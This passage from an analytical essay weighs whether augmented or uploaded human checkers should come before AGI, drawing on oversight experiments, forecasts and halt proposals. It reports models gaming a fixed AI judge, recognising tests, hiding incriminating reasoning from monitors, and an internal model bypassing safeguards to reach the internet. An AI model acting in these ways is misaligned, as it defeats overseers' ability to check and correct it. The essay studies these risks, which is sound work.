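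The best format may also depend on the judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two AI advisers work through their disagreement together instead of debating. The weakest judges did 6.3% better on average than with debate, and stronger ones did about 3% worse. Uploads of ordinary people might therefore need different procedures from much more intelligent augmented researchers.

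### Can a weaker system teach a stronger one?

The loop also assumes that each AGI can help produce a better successor without passing on its faults. Experiments on weak-to-strong generalisation test part of this. Researchers train a strong model using only a weaker model's answers, then compare it with an identical model trained on correct answers. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes the original 2023 result, in which a GPT-4-level model learned from a GPT-2-level one. The stronger model closed a substantial part of the gap between its teacher's performance and that of the model trained on correct answers, even though its training rewarded it for copying its teacher.

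*Trust Functions* (2026) extended this to a chain, where each student becomes the next teacher. A small network predicted which of the teacher's answers were correct, and the student learned mainly from those. On general knowledge, quantitative reasoning and strategy games, the method matched and sometimes beat training on correct answers, and the gains compounded over generations.

The student's improvement seems to have a limit, though. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves under certain assumptions that the student improves at first, then levels off at a point set by the teacher's bias. The student can average out the teacher's random mistakes, but it can't tell a consistent mistake from what it is supposed to learn. If a checker consistently misses the same problem, training on its verdicts could teach the student to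 miss it too.

These results are encouraging about skills but provide little evidence about safety, because the student has no bad aims to hide. An AGI with bad aims could learn everything its teachers know and still keep those aims.

### Training until the system passes

The table's worst results for retraining depend on the assumption that training can teach a system to pass a check without making it any better. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) produced this effect in small language models. The models were trained on school maths problems and rewarded for answers that a fixed AI judge considered correct. The judge saw each solution but not the right answer. The table below shows the results for a model with 1.5 billion parameters over 150 training steps, measured on problems it had not trained on.

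| Judge | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% |
| 3 billion parameters | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% |
| 7 billion parameters | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |

When Wang rewarded the same model for correct answers instead, its accuracy rose by about 5 points, so the model was capable of improving. Judges of similar size from three model families varied widely in how far training fooled them, so size was not the only factor. This is one researcher's work on very small models, and the numbers would not carry over to an AGI. But one would expect the same pattern wherever a system gets many attempts at a check that never changes.

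A critic can slow this down. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a much larger Gemini model on competition-style maths, with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the model's accuracy fell. With a critic trained alongside it, the model reached a slightly higher peak accuracy (74.7% against 72.6%) and stayed near it. A model trained on the true answers reached 77.3%. When the researchers weakened the judge further, the model fooled it sooner, but an extra round of debate made up for that.

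The researchers had to limit the critic to 150 words because, in early trials without a limit, it won nearly every debate whether or not the solution was wrong. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably teach players to fool the judge unless designers restrict them. The problem was visible in these trials because the maths questions had known answers, but there is no answer key for whether an AGI is safe.

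The final check in each round should therefore rely on tests that played no part in training. If developers change an AGI because it failed such a test, they can no longer use that test for the final check. A long chain of AGIs would need many unused tests, and checkers who could keep inventing more.

### Recognised tests and missing evidence

Behavioural tests rely on an AGI acting the same way when tested as it does at work. Current models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. The news site Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI, found signs of this in 41.1% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. Recognition is probably more common in some tests than in others, since a staged chance to seize power is harder to make realistic than an ordinary coding task. Discarding the affected samples and running 70% more tests to replace them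 would therefore probably not correct for it. A model that recognises a test may still behave as it normally would, but its good behaviour is weaker evidence of how it will act at work.

OpenAI cautions in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

Checkers have also depended on the reasoning that models write out before they act. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) said that reading it was one of the only ways investigators had been able to piece together the attack on Hugging Face. This evidence is getting weaker. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) of Astra reports that the model has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor did and is less likely to include anything incriminating. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade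 monitoring, but still concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading a model's reasoning.

The same document says that Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal tasks. OpenAI takes this as a sign of better alignment and may well be right, but a model that leaves less evidence would also draw fewer flags. Forkast reports, in OpenAI's favour, that monitors that look only at a model's actions work better on Astra than on its predecessor. A similar change from one AGI to the next in the loop would make their results hard to compare, and the checkers would need to know whether the newer AGI had fewer faults or they could just see less of what it was doing.

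### What better checkers would change

Augmented checkers would probably help most by keeping detection from falling along the chain. If they kept catching 90% of bad AGIs at every step, where ordinary checkers slipped to 45%, the risk over ten steps would be 22% instead of 54%. The experiments partly support this, because more capable judges missed fewer shortcuts and training fooled them less. However, the benefit varied with the task. In the games that Engels and colleagues ran, a judge's skill at debate rose clearly with general ability, but skill at finding hidden changes in code hardly rose. Extra intelligence might therefore help much more with examining safety cases than with finding deliberately hidden faults.

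Smarter researchers might also design better AGIs. Cutting the share of bad candidates from 20% to 5% would lower the risk over ten steps to about 5% if checkers still caught 90% of the bad ones. If the share stayed at 20%, checkers would have to catch 98% to lower the risk as much.

Uploads would mainly add time for checking. That would help if the evidence existed but was too long for anyone to read, but not if an AGI's written reasoning left out what mattered.

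Copies of one upload would be poor second opinions, because they would tend to share blind spots, as copies of one AI judge do. A project would do better to upload several very different people and count their votes separately. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, combining people's post-debate verdicts by vote raised accuracy from 43.1% to 62.5%, and discussing the verdicts afterwards did not raise it further. In panels of identical AI judges, those in the minority gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones during discussion. Discussion did improve the accuracy of panels of seven different AI judges, from 58.3% to 64.3%.

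Faster or more intelligent checkers would help less with AGIs that can tell when they are being tested. The checkers could stage more convincing tests, but each stronger AGI would also be better at spotting them. They also couldn't stop developers from retraining a rejected AGI until it passed, unless they had authority over the developers and the developers accepted having to scrap their work.

It would also be hard to measure how good the checkers were. To keep the risk over ten steps below 1%, they would have to catch about 99.6% of bad AGIs. Developers could test them by planting AGIs with known faults among the candidates, but the checkers would have to catch about 750 in a row to show that rate with 95% confidence. Uploaded checkers could take this test quickly, and operators could reset them so that they did not learn its pattern. But the planted AGIs would have only faults that developers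 already knew how to create, and would be no stronger than the AGIs developers already knew how to build.

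## What could break the order?

The order fails if someone builds AGI before anybody is ready to check it. This could happen because it takes decades to raise or upload the people who would do the checking, or because competing developers refuse to wait that long. Brain research could also produce a dangerous AI before it produces an upload. If uploads did come first, they might build AGI themselves before they knew how to make it safe.

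### The calendar

A child from an embryo chosen in 2027 would probably be born in 2028 and might be doing research by roughly 2050. Some forecasts put AGI around 2030.

OpenAI's plans are among the fastest. In a September 2026 post called *Research acceleration*, the company set a target of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Such a system would not necessarily be an AGI, but it could help to build one quickly. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the length of tasks AI systems can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need, was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. At that rate, AI systems would go from completing a day's work to completing a year's work in roughly three years, since that takes about eight doublings.

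Sarma and colleagues report that some leaders of AI companies expected AGI within one to four years of early 2026. They also show how much forecasts depend on definitions. In a survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. The 2047 median was 13 years earlier than that of a survey conducted a year before.

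The Forecasting Research Institute published one of the slower forecasts, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, in June 2026. Its median expert predicted AGI by 2050, and its median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record of predictions) by 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the expert panel thought 80% likely. Half of that 80% falls by the median date, so the experts' answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The institute counts a system as AGI only if it outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, so a system that could do most intellectual work about as well as people would probably come sooner.

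| Year | AI | Checkers |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher | The child from an embryo chosen in 2027 is a baby |
| 2030s | Central estimates for AGI from prediction markets and models based on computing power | The child is at school; davidad's uploads might exist by the end of the decade, given unlimited funding |
| 2047 | Median of the large survey; median superforecaster | The child is 19, and might already be doing useful research if as gifted as von Neumann |
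| 2050 | Median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey | The child is 22 and close to starting a research career |
| 2064 | – | Sandberg's median date for uploads |
| 2067 | – | The first children of iterated selection turn 25, if the laboratory methods work by 2036 |

A halt would have to fill the gap. The shortest one that could work begins just before AGI would otherwise arrive, and ends when the checkers have finished the research they need to do. Its length in years is

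*C* + *R* − *A*

where *C* is the year the checkers are ready to start, *R* is how many years their research takes, and *A* is the year AGI would otherwise have arrived. The next table sets *R* at 10. That is fairly modest, since Yudkowsky and Soares speak of "years or decades".

| Checkers | Ready | Halt needed if AGI is due in 2028 | If due in 2035 | If due in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uploads, on davidad's date | 2040 | 22 years | 15 years | None |
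| Embryo selection | 2050 | 32 | 25 | 10 |
| Uploads, on Sandberg's date | 2064 | 46 | 39 | 24 |
| Iterated selection | 2067 | 49 | 42 | 27 |
| Iterated selection, after a first group has grown up healthy | 2087 | 69 | 62 | 47 |

Only one combination of dates needs no halt, and it pairs the most optimistic date for uploads with one of the latest for AGI. Embryo selection needs the shortest halt of the embryo-based methods, but it would add only a few IQ points, so the halt would gain little. Gene editing in adults could shorten the wait a lot because it doesn't require waiting for children to grow up. If doctors had a working treatment by 2035 and AGI was due in 2028, the halt would last 17 years, but nobody can say when such a treatment will exist.

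Uploads that worked ten times faster than people might finish the ten years of research in one, which would take nine years off the upload rows in the table. But the first uploads may run slower than people. Governments also can't know when AGI is about to arrive, so they would have to start the halt early and keep it going longer than the table shows.

The calculation is different for route 4, because its limited AGI is supposed to come before the uploads. If developers had that AGI in 2028 and it helped to produce uploads by 2038, every developer in the world would have to avoid building anything stronger for those ten years, even though a system close to AGI already existed and everyone knew it could be done.

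### The pauses of 2026

Yudkowsky and Soares want the halt to come first even if augmentation is fast. In the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It*, they write that even if weaker AI systems helped make people much smarter than Einstein, those people probably still could not solve alignment quickly during an arms race.

AI companies slowed down in 2026, but only for weeks at a time. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, after an internal model bypassed its safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, said in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that the pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. They added that they were making such decisions without knowing whether other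 developers followed comparable standards.

Anthropic announced the same day that it was moving the first stage of training for its next model from November to January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress on safety. The company is also trying out a 14-day waiting period after training a model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable.

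One reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) replied that the pause was more than a delay, because Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. That move could matter more than the six weeks, since it changes how fast safety work advances relative to everything else.

Still, a 32-year halt is about 280 times as long as a six-week delay. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked for an extra year or two, which is much longer than any of these pauses but shorter than the shortest halt in the table. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would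 stop if it came to believe that people could not build AI safely.

He also explains that six weeks seems long to an AI company because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. This is a problem for route 3, which relies on a lead. In the example above, Salamon assumed a lead of four years. If uploads did research ten times faster than people, a three-month lead would give them only two and a half years' worth of work before a rival caught up.

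The pace is also increasing. METR, a nonprofit that studies AI capabilities, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. According to WPXI, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping.

It is unclear how heavily investors punish a company for waiting. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, less than two weeks after they first went on sale. One day's price is weak evidence, but it suggests that investors can tolerate a short delay. They might react differently to one that lasted decades.

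Amodei hopes that a leading company can pull its rivals toward safer practices, partly because they compete for the same recruits. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that staying in the lead also drives everyone to go faster. He notes that Amodei admits a company can set an example from second place. If so, Anthropic could give up its lead and keep some of its influence. But this would slow only the leader, and augmenting or uploading people first requires every developer to stop.

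OpenAI's proposal comes closer to augmenting people first. Altman and Brockman want limits on how far superintelligence can exceed people, and say the limits could rise as confidence in safety methods increases "and as human capabilities grow". Augmenting people would then be one way to get the limits raised. However, the proposal does not say where the limits should be. It would also allow some superintelligence before anyone had been augmented, and it depends on other developers accepting the same standard.

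Governments have shown little interest in halting AI development. The Associated Press reported in late September that President Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* reported in November that both the American and Chinese governments had refused to slow AI through regulation. They have agreed on smaller measures, such as a hotline for reporting incidents. Robert Trager (2026), writing in *Foreign Affairs*, sees little hope at present of a binding treaty between them on the pace of AI, because each seems to believe it has to outpace the other. He proposes a new international body to set standards, modelled on the boards that do this for global finance. Such a body might make AI safer, but it would not delay superintelligence by decades.

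### What a long halt would have to verify

MIRI's governance researchers drafted an international agreement in 2025. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit how much computing power anyone could use to train an AI. Inspectors would track AI chips and check what their owners did with them. The agreement would also ban research that brought superintelligence closer or made the rules harder to verify. To enforce all this, inspectors would need to know three things:

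1. **Where the chips are.** This includes the chips already in use as well as new ones, and any that a country makes in secret.
2. **What the chips are doing.** A data centre that answers customers' questions may look much like one that is training a new model.
3. **What researchers are learning.** A better training method lets a developer do the same work with fewer chips.

The ban on research becomes more important as the halt goes on. Suppose that training an AGI would take 100,000 chips at the start, and inspectors can reliably find any site with more than 1,000. If better methods halve the number of chips needed every two years, it would take about 13 years for a project to need fewer than 1,000, and inspectors could then no longer be sure of finding it. If the ban slows this to one halving every five years, it would take about 33 years. These numbers are made up, but they show how a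 halt could last long enough for embryo selection, or end before the children reached secondary school, depending on how well governments enforced the research ban, which is the hardest rule to enforce.

Theoretical research leaves little for inspectors to find, so enforcement would mostly depend on laws, informers and the researchers' own willingness to stop. MIRI's drafters concede that new methods could weaken their agreement and that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it.

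More than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed a different kind of halt in October 2026. Under the proposal, as two of them explained to Nautilus, manufacturers would stop making chips that can train new frontier models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which would run existing models efficiently but lack operations that training needs. Manufacturers could also set up these chips to run only approved models. A few companies dominate much of the supply chain for advanced chips, so governments would have relatively few factories to watch.

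This would make a pause hard to reverse quickly, because a government that changed its mind would still have to wait for new training chips. But inspectors would have to keep track of the old chips until they wore out. The proposed pause would last about ten years, which in the table of halts is enough only if AGI would otherwise have come around 2050. If AGI was due in 2028, governments would have to renew the pause at least twice for the earliest uploads, and three times for embryo selection. A 32-year halt would span eight American presidential terms, and any president during that time could end it.

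A chip-based halt also causes a problem for uploads, because they need a great deal of hardware. Inspectors would have to allow some very large computers for running uploads, and make sure that nobody used those computers to train an AI. Inference-only chips might not be suitable, because an upload has to keep changing its synapses to learn. Augmentation is easier to combine with a halt, since it needs laboratories and clinics more than data centres.

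Many critics think countries could never agree to a treaty halting AI development in the first place. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) said that slowing the AI race could be even harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear treaties. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that difficulty is no excuse for not trying if the alternative is extinction. They may be right that a halt is worth attempting, but that doesn't make one more likely to last 30 years.

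### Brain-like AI

Trying to speed up uploading may produce brain-like AI instead. Salamon pointed out in her talk that the hardware, imaging and neuroscience that uploads need would all speed up brain-like AI too. She did not know whether they would speed up uploads or brain-like AI more.

Brain-like AI is a bad result for the ordered path because it may combine the disadvantages of uploads and of AI built from the ground up. *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) describes safety as a J-shaped function of how closely an AI resembles a brain. An AI built from the ground up is relatively tidy, so people have some chance of giving it the aims they want. An AI loosely modelled on the brain is messier and harder to align, but still lacks human compassion. It would bring human values with it only if it copied the brain so closely that it was an upload.

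A two-day workshop held after the 2011 Singularity Summit tried to decide whether to promote emulation in spite of this. The discussion page *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress* quotes some of its findings. The participants put the chance of a good outcome at roughly 14% if AI built from the ground up came first. They still advised against accelerating upload technology, mainly because they thought work on emulation would, if anything, bring superintelligence sooner. They acknowledged many shortcomings in how the workshop had collected its estimates, so the 14% is best taken as a record of how pessimistic a small group was.

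The choice depends on how often a push for uploads would actually end in uploads. Suppose the push is certain to produce either uploads or brain-like AI before anything else, and let *u* be the chance that it is uploads. If the chance of a good outcome is *g* after uploads and *b* after brain-like AI, the push is better than the workshop's 14% only if

*ug* + (1 − *u*)*b* > 0.14

With made-up values of 40% for *g* and 5% for *b*, the push is worthwhile if *u* is above about 26%. If *g* is only 25%, *u* must be at least 45%. So even someone who much prefers uploads to other kinds of AI should oppose a push that rarely produces them.

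Some critics of emulation think it seldom would. They argue that solving part of the problem is worse than solving none of it:

1. A brain has many components, and some are far easier to measure and model than others.
2. Researchers will therefore be able to copy some of what makes brains intelligent long before they can copy a whole person.
3. AI companies are better placed than anyone to turn those parts into stronger AI.
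4. So the research does harm at every stage until the last, and most projects stall before then.

Researchers could make this worse by using machine learning to fill in whatever they could not measure. Training a component to be useful is easier than making it work as it did in the original person. Each gap filled this way could make the program more capable and less like the person, and would show AI companies how to do the same. The start-up Flourish, reportedly funded with $500 million, already hopes to discover the brain's core algorithm.

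An upload project would be hard to keep secret until it succeeds, because it would need many specialists over many years and some of them would leave. Even learning that a method works would help outsiders copy it. Copying the brain without trying to understand it would be safer if it were possible, but modellers have to understand a good deal about neurons to turn a scan into a running program. Mapping may be the least risky part of the work, because a wiring diagram does not show how a brain learns.

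Some people doubt that brain-like AI would come first. One reader discussing the workshop's findings argued that a model of a neuron brings researchers little closer to intelligence, just as having transistors doesn't show them how to build an AI. Another replied that evolution had already shaped neurons for intelligence, and that researchers could learn how to connect them by studying real brains. Some parts of the brain are also simpler than others, so researchers could probably simulate those before the whole. The reply seems stronger, although nobody has yet built a powerful AI this way.

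### Which research favours uploads?

Eth's solution is to promote tools that are needed for uploading but not for brain-like AI. Uploading requires detailed knowledge of the brain, whereas designers of brain-like AI can work from general principles and invent their own methods where they don't understand the brain's. Eth thinks the necessary details include chemical events inside synapses, which researchers would have to observe in a living brain. He therefore recommends nanoscale neural probes, tiny sensors that could record such events in many places at once. Nobody had developed them when he wrote, and the optical methods that record the most neurons today still don't work in people.

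Eth admits that the probes could also help brain-like AI to overtake AI built from the ground up, but he expects this to matter less. Suppose brain-like AI is two years ahead of uploads, and AI built from the ground up is ten years ahead of both. If the probes sped up uploads by three years relative to brain-like AI, and brain-like AI by three years relative to AI built from the ground up, uploads would overtake brain-like AI, but brain-like AI would still arrive after AI built from the ground up. Eth also thinks that faster hardware could favour uploads over brain-like AI, because simulating a brain in detail takes more computing power. A halt that restricts chips could therefore favour brain-like AI over uploads.

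His argument assumes that uploads and brain-like AI would arrive at about the same time, and that AI built from the ground up would arrive well before or well after both. By 2026, AI built from the ground up looked well ahead. Developers have built their most capable systems mostly without new discoveries about the brain, which weakens the case against emulation research. If AGI is a few years away in any case, a partial model of a brain can't bring it forward by much. The Foresight Institute, which runs workshops and grants on emulation, says that shorter AGI timelines have led some people to ask whether uploads could be sped up enough to arrive first. It also says that earlier concerns that neuroscience could speed up AGI never led to a consensus.

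Short timelines make upload research both less dangerous and less useful, because it is less likely to produce results in time to matter. If governments froze ordinary AI development for 40 years, uploads would have time to arrive, but brain research would be one of the main remaining ways to reach AGI. A halt that allowed upload research would therefore need rules about which results researchers could publish and who could use them. It could still fail if governments monitored only AI companies and not neuroscience institutes.

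### A world with uploads is unstable

Salamon called a world with uploads "not a stable state" because she expected the uploads to go on to build AGI. She listed four stable states it might end up in: extinction, totalitarian rule, an intelligence explosion that people control, and one they don't control. Uploading people first helps only if it makes the controlled explosion, or another safe outcome, more likely.

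Uploads' speed is dangerous if everyone has it. If human researchers were 20 years from AGI, uploads working ten times faster would be two years away. They would also do 20 years' worth of safety research in that time, so they would be no better prepared than people would have been after 20 years. Uploading would help only if careful groups had a larger share of the uploads than they now have of the researchers, or if somebody restrained the other groups.

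Participants in the discussion of the 2011 workshop disagreed about whether careful groups could get that share. One thought it no more likely than making AI safe without uploads. Another thought it more likely, because safe AGI is much harder to build than unsafe AGI. A careful group would therefore need a large advantage in a race to AGI, but only a small one in a race to uploads. The same participant argued that a group that controlled the uploads would already be so powerful that it would have little reason to hurry on to AGI, even if it hadn't started out caring about safety. That argument is good if the group has a long lead, but much weaker if its rivals are three months behind.

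Eth is fairly optimistic about the uploads themselves. He draws on a book about an economy of uploads by the economist Robin Hanson, who predicts that most uploads would be smarter, more patient and less prone to mistakes than people today. Hanson also finds weak evidence that they would be more law-abiding, better coordinated and more focused on preparing for disasters. Such uploads might be able to agree not to build unsafe AGI. But Hanson also expects fierce economic competition, and Eth worries that companies might then see safeguards as too expensive.

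Superintelligence could arrive without anyone building an AGI if an upload's owners repeatedly altered copies of it and kept the best ones. Eth expects this to be much slower than improving an AI built from scratch, because a brain's structure is messy and limits how far anyone can improve it. He thinks people would probably have time to intervene. If he is right, the more urgent problem is stopping uploads from building an ordinary AGI too soon.

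So the halt would have to continue after the first upload ran, and cover the uploads too, until they had finished their safety research. Uploads would be harder to police than people. If an inspector visited a data centre once a month, uploads running 100 times faster than people would have more than eight years to think between visits. Other uploads could inspect more often, but somebody would first have to make sure that those inspectors were trustworthy.

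## Is the ordered path safer than building AGI directly?

The ordered path has to improve on the best version of the default path, in which AI systems do most of the alignment research. That version doesn't require halting AI development or making new advances in biology. Its weakness is that people may not be able to tell whether the AI's research is right.

### AI systems as alignment researchers

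OpenAI made this its official plan in July 2023. It gave its new superalignment team four years and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. To build an automated alignment researcher, the team planned to find a training method that still worked when people could not judge every answer, then check the resulting system for bad behaviour and suspicious internal workings. It would also deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its checks caught them.

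The team's two leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after announcing it, before the plan got a real test. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, went to Anthropic, where he has worked on a similar project.

In his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith argues that automating this work is very important and has a real chance of success, though it could fail in many ways. He calls the goal an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI that people can safely use and that does alignment research better than they do. It would not have to be superintelligent. Developers would have to align only this system themselves, and it would then help them align the harder ones.

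Anthropic has since tried parts of the idea. Its *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) examines whether AI can speed up alignment research as it already speeds up the building of new models. In the underlying experiment, described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents the open problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and improved on the results, and they outperformed human researchers. The problem suited the agents because experimenters can score each attempt against withheld correct answers.

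A broader study followed in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, chose ten failures that public benchmarks already measure. Examples are deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to break its rules). For each failure, the experiment worked roughly like this:

1. An automated researcher, run by Claude, proposed a training method and training data for another model.
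2. It tested the retrained model on several safety benchmarks at once, and checked that the model had kept its general abilities.
3. It used the results to improve the method and tried again.
4. The experimenters tried the best methods on benchmarks that the automated researcher had not been optimising, in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on larger models.

According to Anthropic, Claude found methods that improved the target benchmarks for all ten failures without making the models less capable. On deception, the automated researchers closed 85% of the safety gap, while human researchers closed 20%. The best methods also passed the additional tests and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

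This is good evidence that AI can already do some useful alignment research. The withheld benchmarks matter most, because they make it less likely that Claude had only taught the models to pass particular tests. But people had already identified every failure in the study and knew how to measure it. A model that hid its aims until it had real power might do well on all of these benchmarks. A factor of 4.7 in size is also small compared with the gap between today's models and superintelligence. The comparison with human researchers is harder to interpret, because the automated researchers reached 85% by testing repeatedly, and people can't run nearly as many tests in the same time.

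### Who would check the AI's proposals?

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) questions a common version of the plan. In this version, developers start with AI agents that can do empirical alignment work, such as running experiments, designing tests and attacking models to find their weaknesses. They then confirm that the agents are not scheming (strategically pursuing a hidden objective).

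By that definition, an agent that isn't scheming might still sometimes cheat to get a high score, or it might just be wrong. Suppose it produces a 400-page theory of why a superintelligence would keep its aims while redesigning itself. People could repeat the experiments and check the proofs with a program, but they would still have to judge whether the theory's definition of "keeping its aims" covered everything that mattered, which no benchmark could test.

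MIRI objects that researchers who can't recognise a correct solution to alignment can't check an AI's proposed solution either. The two Anthropic studies don't resolve this objection, because both used problems where people could score the results.

A reader of Carlsmith's essay added that research on making AI more capable is easier to automate than alignment research, because developers can ultimately measure its success by revenue, or later by how many chips and how much electricity an AI-run economy produces. Measuring success at alignment depends on human judgement, which may be faulty. If the reader is right, automated researchers will advance the capability frontier faster than the safety range, however hard developers try to prevent it.

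Defenders of the default path can reply that much alignment research has measurable results, and that progress on the measurable part should help with the rest. For example, better tools for reading a network's internal workings would make it easier to judge a theory about the network's aims. AI systems acting as critics could also help people find mistakes, though debate experiments have had mixed results.

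On the ordered path, ordinary people could not check the augmented researchers' design either. MIRI's objection therefore favours this path only if augmented people have better judgement and are more trustworthy than the best AI researchers available, and there is little evidence that their judgement would be better.

The answer also depends heavily on how hard alignment turns out to be. Carlsmith separates the difficulty of the problem, which nobody controls, from how competently people respond to it. If alignment is easy, automated researchers will probably manage it, and decades of augmentation would mostly be a waste of time. But if it is very hard, they may fail no matter how many there are. Carlsmith is disturbed by how many approaches seem to imply that "if the problem is hard, then our plan is to die", but he warns that preparing for the worst case is not always the best use of extra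 effort.

### Two transitions instead of one

If uploads come first, there are two dangerous steps instead of one: the arrival of uploads and then the second transition, to superintelligent AI. Let *f* be the chance that the arrival of uploads goes well, *s* the chance that the second transition then goes well, and *d* the chance of success on the default path. Uploads first is safer only if

*fs* > *d*

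If *d* is 0.5 and *f* is 0.9, *s* has to be above 0.56. If *f* is only 0.7, *s* has to be above 0.71. So besides being safe themselves, uploads have to make the later move to AI safer than it would be today.

*Superintelligence 27* lists Bostrom's reasons for thinking that uploading people first might make the later transition to AI safer. Uploading first could give a longer lead, narrow the gap between AI and its controllers, and make that transition less explosive. He also thought that uploads smarter than people would bring some of the benefits of augmentation.

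Bostrom was less sure that the arrival of uploads would itself be safer than the arrival of AI. He considered three supposed advantages and had doubts about each:

| Supposed advantage of uploads | Bostrom's doubts |
|---|---|
| People already understand how human minds perform | They would know less about how an altered upload would behave, and engineers can design an AI to be understood |
| Uploads inherit human values | This might take a more accurate copy than one that is good enough to do paid work, and humans are often not very nice |
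| The change would be slower, and so easier to control | It is not clear why it would be slower, and a slower change makes it more likely that several powers will compete |

Grace, who wrote the summary, also doubted that the change would be slow, because progress in emulation might come abruptly.

Bostrom's case for promoting emulation depends on timing, as well as on pessimism about controlling AI and little fear of brain-like AI, a second transition or competing powers. The case is stronger for someone who expects uploads and AI at about the same time, presumably because promoting emulation can change which comes first only if the two are close. It is also stronger for someone who wants superintelligence to arrive neither very early nor very late.

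The condition about close timing looks much harder to meet now than it did in 2014. Most forecasts put AGI well before uploads, so promoting emulation would probably not change the order unless AI were also delayed. Bostrom's argument is therefore more relevant to a world where AI development is halted for a long time than to the present one.

He also noted that people alive today have a reason to prefer speed, because many of them will die this century and advanced technology might save them. A sequence that adds decades could be safer for humanity as a whole but worse for most people alive today.

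### A worked comparison

A comparison of the two paths also has to include what happens if someone tries the ordered path and the order breaks. The following numbers are all invented:

- The default path succeeds with probability 0.5.
- If the order holds, uploads arrive safely with probability 0.9 and the second transition then goes well with probability 0.8. Both go well with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.
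- If the order breaks, the chance of success is 0.45. This is lower than 0.5 because people spent effort on uploads that could have gone into alignment, or because brain research hastened AI.

If *h* is the chance that the order holds, the ordered path succeeds with probability

0.72*h* + 0.45(1 − *h*)

This exceeds 0.5 when *h* is above 0.05 / 0.27, or about 19%. The ordered path succeeds 58.5% of the time if the chance of holding is 50%, but 46.4% of the time if that chance is 5%, in which case attempting it would make things slightly worse.

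To see which input matters most, let *c* be the cost of a broken order, which is 0.05 in the example. The chance that the order holds then has to be greater than

*c* / (*fs* − *d* + *c*)

The next table changes one input at a time by 0.1 and keeps the others at their starting values.

| Input | Starting value | Required chance of holding if the input is 0.1 less favourable to the ordered path | If it is 0.1 more favourable |
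|---|---|---|---|
| Success on the default path | 0.5 | 29% | 14% |
| Safe arrival of uploads | 0.9 | 26% | 14% |
| Success of the second transition | 0.8 | 28% | 14% |
| Cost of a broken order | 0.05 | 41% | None, because even a failed attempt helps |

The harm from a broken order has the largest effect, partly because a change of 0.1 is large relative to its starting value of 0.05. Doubling the harm to 0.1 would raise the required chance of success to 31%. If a failed attempt did no harm, the ordered path would be worth trying however unlikely it was to work.

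But people disagree far more about the default path than about the other inputs. Someone who gives it a 5% chance of going well, and thinks a broken order would lower that to 4.5%, should prefer the ordered path even if the order has only a 1% chance of holding. Someone who gives the default path an 80% chance should reject the ordered path even if the order were certain to hold, because its chance of going well would still be only 72%. This explains why Yudkowsky and Soares can favour a halt they know will be very hard to achieve, while developers who expect alignment to go well see no reason to wait.

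The model also leaves out other catastrophes that could happen during a long wait, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Suppose the ordered path takes 40 years longer and the annual risk of such a catastrophe is 0.1%. The chance of success if the order holds then falls from 0.72 to 0.69, and the required chance that the order holds rises to 21%. If the annual risk is 1%, the chance of success falls to 0.48, so the default path is safer even if the order is certain to hold.

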